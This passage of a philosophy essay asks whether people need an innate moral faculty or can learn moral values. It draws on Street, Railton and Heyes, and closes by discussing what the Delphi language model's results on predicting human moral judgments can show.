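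Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than accept that most of our values are mistaken. On the anti-realist view she favours, evaluative truths depend on our evaluative attitudes, so it is no coincidence that many of our values are correct. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her judgments all fit together and fit the facts. People could then learn moral truths and make moral mistakes. Someone in Railton's town whose contempt for gay people depended on false beliefs about them would be wrong by her own standards. But a torturer who had all the facts right and whose values fitted together perfectly might have no reason to stop.

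## Does a learning account rule out a special faculty?

Street's dilemma applies to a special moral faculty as much as to learning. If natural selection gave people a moral sense, we can ask why it should have favoured an accurate one, just as we can ask about the feelings that learning starts from. The choice between a faculty and learning therefore depends on what each explains. If general learning could enable a child without a special faculty to grow up to make moral judgments as well as most adults do, the faculty would be unnecessary for competent moral judgment, but people might still have one.

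### The argument from economy

That conclusion relies on a principle of economy, that we shouldn't believe in something if we can explain everything just as well without it. Biologists gave up the vital spirit for this reason. Railton similarly argues that generic learning with revisable starting assumptions may do the job of innate modules.

A simpler case shows how much the economy of an explanation can establish. Some biscuits have disappeared from a plate, and a trail of crumbs leads to the dog's basket. The dog could have eaten them all, so there is no need to suppose that the child's brother ate any. Crumbs on the brother's chin would still be evidence that he did. If his chin is clean, the suspicion is unsupported, though he may have eaten one and wiped his chin.

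How much a clean chin lowers the probability that he ate some depends on how messily he eats. Suppose we initially thought he was as likely as not to have eaten some. If he gets crumbs on his chin four times out of five when he eats, a clean chin lowers the probability to 1/6. If he gets them there only one time in ten, the probability drops only slightly, to 9/19, or about 47 percent.

A successful learning theory would make a special moral faculty unnecessary, but people could still have one, because evolution can produce more than we need. Nearly everyone has two kidneys, for example, though a person can live with one. To show that the faculty is also unsupported, learning theorists would have to explain away the apparent evidence for it, such as how much young children know about right and wrong. To show that it is absent, they would need a test that would probably detect it if it existed.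 Brain scans are not such a test, because they can miss a mechanism that shares a region with others.

Heyes accuses moral psychologists of a bias towards innate explanations, but she thinks it would be just as harmful to prefer learning because it is simpler. She wants evidence that a moral ability varies with people's genes and not with their experience before anyone accepts that it is innate.

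The argument from economy also works best against a faculty that is meant only to explain why people judge as they do. Rational insight and moral perception are also meant to explain how people's judgments can be knowledge. A full account of a calculator's circuits explains why it displays 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, but not why 12 is the right answer. Similarly, even if a learning theory explained every moral judgment that anyone makes, a faculty might still be needed to supply the assumption that pain is bad, fix what counts as getting morality right, or justify the principles that connect ordinary features with value. Railton's reply, which might cover all three roles, is that every kind of learning needs starting points, and that they are acceptable as long as the learner can revise them.

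### The assumption that pain is bad

A child doesn't need a moral faculty to find her own pain bad. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton attributes this to the affective system, which marks things as good or bad and prompts creatures to approach or withdraw. People share this system with other mammals, and it also responds to food and danger.

Learning less easily explains why she cares about her brother's pain, because she could predict his howls perfectly without caring about them. Perhaps she has to start with an unlearned assumption that other people's pain is bad too. Human vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above, which is why a crater can look like a hill in an upside-down photograph. Ordinary vision uses this assumption without a special faculty for knowing where light comes from. A general learner could likewise use an assumption about pain without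 a separate capacity to detect wrongness. A nativist could fairly call the assumption a piece of innate morality, but it would be a much smaller piece than Mikhail's moral grammar.

Some evidence suggests that people's responses to others' feelings can be revised, as Railton's reply requires. Heyes describes a 1982 experiment in which participants in a game smiled while seeing someone grimace, or grimaced while seeing someone smile. After only 16 of these occasions, recordings from their facial muscles showed that they were more likely than other people to smile at a grimace and grimace at a smile. The recordings don't prove that they enjoyed anyone's distress. But if experience can turn sympathy into something like spite this easily, a learner who can revise her starting points won't necessarily improve them.

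### What counts as getting it right

A moral learner also needs a standard of success. A girl who practises darts gets better at hitting the bullseye, but practice won't teach her that she should aim for it.

Railton takes his standard for morality, six marks of a moral point of view, from existing practice. He admits that he couldn't refute someone who replaced the concept of value with "calue", or knowledge with "shmowledge". A woman could similarly adopt "shmorality", which resembles morality except that harm to foreigners doesn't count, and learn to apply it flawlessly. If Railton objects that shmorality isn't impartial, she can answer that impartiality is a mark of morality and that she is doing something else.

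His reply about revisable starting points doesn't remove this difficulty, because she needs a standard for judging which revisions are improvements. A special faculty wouldn't remove it either. A thermometer can be wrong only because the temperature doesn't depend on what it shows. Likewise, if people have a faculty that detects wrongness, something other than the faculty makes acts wrong. If instead an act were wrong just because the faculty condemned it, the faculty could never be mistaken, and creatures whose moral sense approved of malice would be as right as we are.

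### Justifying the principles

Learning might lead a child to believe that hurting people is wrong without justifying her belief. Intuitionists think that she needs a moral principle before she can draw any moral conclusion from what happens, and that only insight can justify that principle.

Railton would answer that people are entitled to rely on some things before they have justified them, as an infant has to rely on her own eyes and memory. He also reads Hume as saying that logical reasoning depends on this kind of trust. If a person had to justify each step of an argument before taking it, the justification would have steps that also needed justifying, and she would never finish. So intuitionists also have to rely on their own understanding without proving it first.

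This shows that it is unreasonable to demand proof from the learner, but people with terrible assumptions can use the same defence. A man who assumes that only his own family's pain matters can say that he has to start somewhere too. People can often discover that their eyes have misled them, as when someone who mistakes a bush for a bear looks at it from another side. But whatever experience the man has of other people's pain, he needs a further moral assumption to see it as a reason to change his mind.

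Railton's reply therefore works best for the assumption that pain is bad, and less well here. It explains why it can be reasonable to keep a principle that has survived criticism, but not why the child's principle deserved her trust in the first place and the man's did not. Rational insight would explain the difference if anyone who understood the child's principle could see that it was true. Even so, on modest versions of intuitionism, people would see this with the same understanding they use in mathematics, rather than with a special moral faculty.

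### A brain region for reading

Learning can itself produce a specialised capacity, but the argument from economy treats learning and a special faculty as alternatives. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time very few people could read, so natural selection can hardly have produced a brain region for reading. Yet in people who can read, a small region on the underside of the brain, usually on the left, responds especially strongly to written words. It is in much the same place in readers of English and Chinese. The region becomes tuned to words as people learn to read, even in adulthood. Some people with damage there can no longer read but can still speak and write.

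Discovering a brain region that responded only to wrongdoing, or a patient who had lost her moral judgment and nothing else, would be good evidence of a specialised moral capacity, but it would not show that the capacity was innate. Someone could mistakenly conclude that it was, just as a scientist who knew nothing about the history of writing might well think that people were born with a reading faculty.

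### Is morality a gadget?

Heyes thinks that several distinctively human abilities, such as language, imitation and understanding other minds, developed in the same way as reading. She calls them "cognitive gadgets", in contrast to the "cognitive instincts" that some evolutionary psychologists believe in. On her view, children build these gadgets from older, genetically inherited parts, with help from the people around them. The gadgets improved over the generations because some versions spread through the culture and others died out.

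To find out whether morality is a gadget too, Heyes distinguishes between learning from other people and learning about them. A child learns from someone when what she learns depends on what that person already knows. For instance, children in West Africa learn from adults how to prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it. A child who tried to discover a safe method by herself would almost certainly poison herself first. But children can learn to recognise faces just by seeing plenty of them, even if the people they see can't recognise faces in the same way because of brain damage. This is learning about people, since it doesn't depend on what they know.

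A child who hits her brother may learn from both his howl and her father's frown. She can learn from the howl how hitting affects her brother, even if he is a baby with no idea of right and wrong. Her father frowns because he thinks hitting is wrong, so she can learn from the frown something he already knew, even if he doesn't intend to teach her. Heyes says that morality can "leak" out of people through their reactions and choice of words. She cites a study in which parents talked about a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents said equally often that people should help members of their own group and members of another group, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help their own. Four-year-olds also express a stronger obligation towards their own group, which they may have learned from hints their parents gave unknowingly.

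Lessons of this kind can last after the approval ends. Heyes points out that rats and pigeons often go on doing what earned them a reward long after the rewards stop, especially if the rewards came only now and then. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys also rewards her only now and then, because he is sometimes out of the room, so she may keep sharing when he is no longer around.

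Railton puts more weight on what children work out for themselves. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he illustrates this with a substitute teacher who tells three- and four-year-olds to raise their hands before they speak, which they do. If she tells them to jab the child next to them with a pencil, they refuse, because it would hurt the other child. Railton concludes that children can judge harm independently of people in authority. His conclusion seems right, but the example doesn't show that children learn about harm on their own. They could have learned from their parents that it is wrong to hurt people, and applied that lesson to the teacher's instruction.

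Heyes reported that after about a year of reading moral psychology she could not settle whether morality is a gadget, partly because researchers know too little about what children see and hear in everyday life. She also allows that morality, unlike reading, may have no mechanism of its own. Children might learn distinctive moral beliefs and preferences from their elders and use general abilities to apply them. They would then inherit morality much as they inherit recipes, and calling it a faculty would be a mistake.

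Heyes's proposal weakens the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, since adults can teach children what they could not discover from their own experience. But it also raises the question of what justified the moral rules that earlier generations passed on. People can test a method of preparing manioc by checking whether those who eat it fall ill. A moral rule can spread because it is correct, but also because the groups that follow it have more children or conquer their neighbours.

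If people acquire a specialised moral capacity by learning, it is by definition not an innate moral faculty, but it could easily be a form of moral perception. A fluent reader can't help reading a familiar word when she looks at it, and someone with the right upbringing might see cruelty just as automatically. Her perception would have a special function, but it would escape Mackie's complaint because it would consist of ordinary abilities that experience had adapted to a new use. A learning account doesn't rule out rational insight either, because intuitionists already accept that people may need experience to understand a principle that experience doesn't justify.

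The learning argument's conclusion, that people can learn moral value without a special moral faculty, can mean that they don't need such a faculty to start learning. They could still have one by the time they finish.

### What artificial learners can show

In 2017, Railton called the success of artificial networks with fairly generic designs a glimpse of a "proof of possibility" for what learning can contribute to a mind. If a system with no moral module learns to make moral distinctions, not every learner needs such a module, though children might still have one.

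In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white people in the United States. The model had already learned from a large amount of text and from common-sense questions. The resulting system, Delphi, predicts what such people would say about a new situation.

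Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8 percent of the time on situations left out of its training. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023 without this training, matched them 79.5 percent of the time. Delphi's verdicts also depended on context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. In a test with 259 situations, the researchers added details to simple descriptions. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and 74.5 percent of the time they also shifted by the same amount.

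These results count against the idea that learning subtle moral distinctions from examples requires an innate moral grammar. But Delphi trained on 1.7 million judgments, and a child would have to take in nearly 1,200 a day to meet that many in her first four years. With only 0.1 percent of those examples, or about 1,700 judgments, Delphi still did surprisingly well, reaching 86.9 percent. Any child could get that many in four years, at little more than one a day.

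Delphi's underlying model had already learned from far more language than a child will ever hear, so the comparison is still unfair to the child. Ordinary text is full of people praising, blaming and making excuses for each other, and Jiang and colleagues accept that language models pick up some moral sense from it. The 1,700 examples may mostly have taught the model how to express what it had already learned. So Delphi doesn't show that a general learner could acquire a moral sense from the evidence a child gets.

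In Heyes's terms, Delphi learned from people who already had moral views. It had no experience of hurting someone and being surprised by their distress, so it is a better model of how people pass on their culture's morality than of how a child might discover that hitting is bad. Railton suggests another kind of training, in which machines observe people for many hours and learn to predict what they will do next, as infants do. If such a machine learned to distinguish wrongs from accidents without being given any moral judgments, it would be much stronger evidence against the poverty argument than Delphi is.

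Delphi also shows why learners need a standard of success. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, most often those about people's wealth or social class. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people should have these rights, the figure fell to 0.2 percent. They counted every disagreement as an error. They took this standard from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, assuming that everyone has the rights it lists, and couldn't have got it from the judgments that Delphi had learned to predict.
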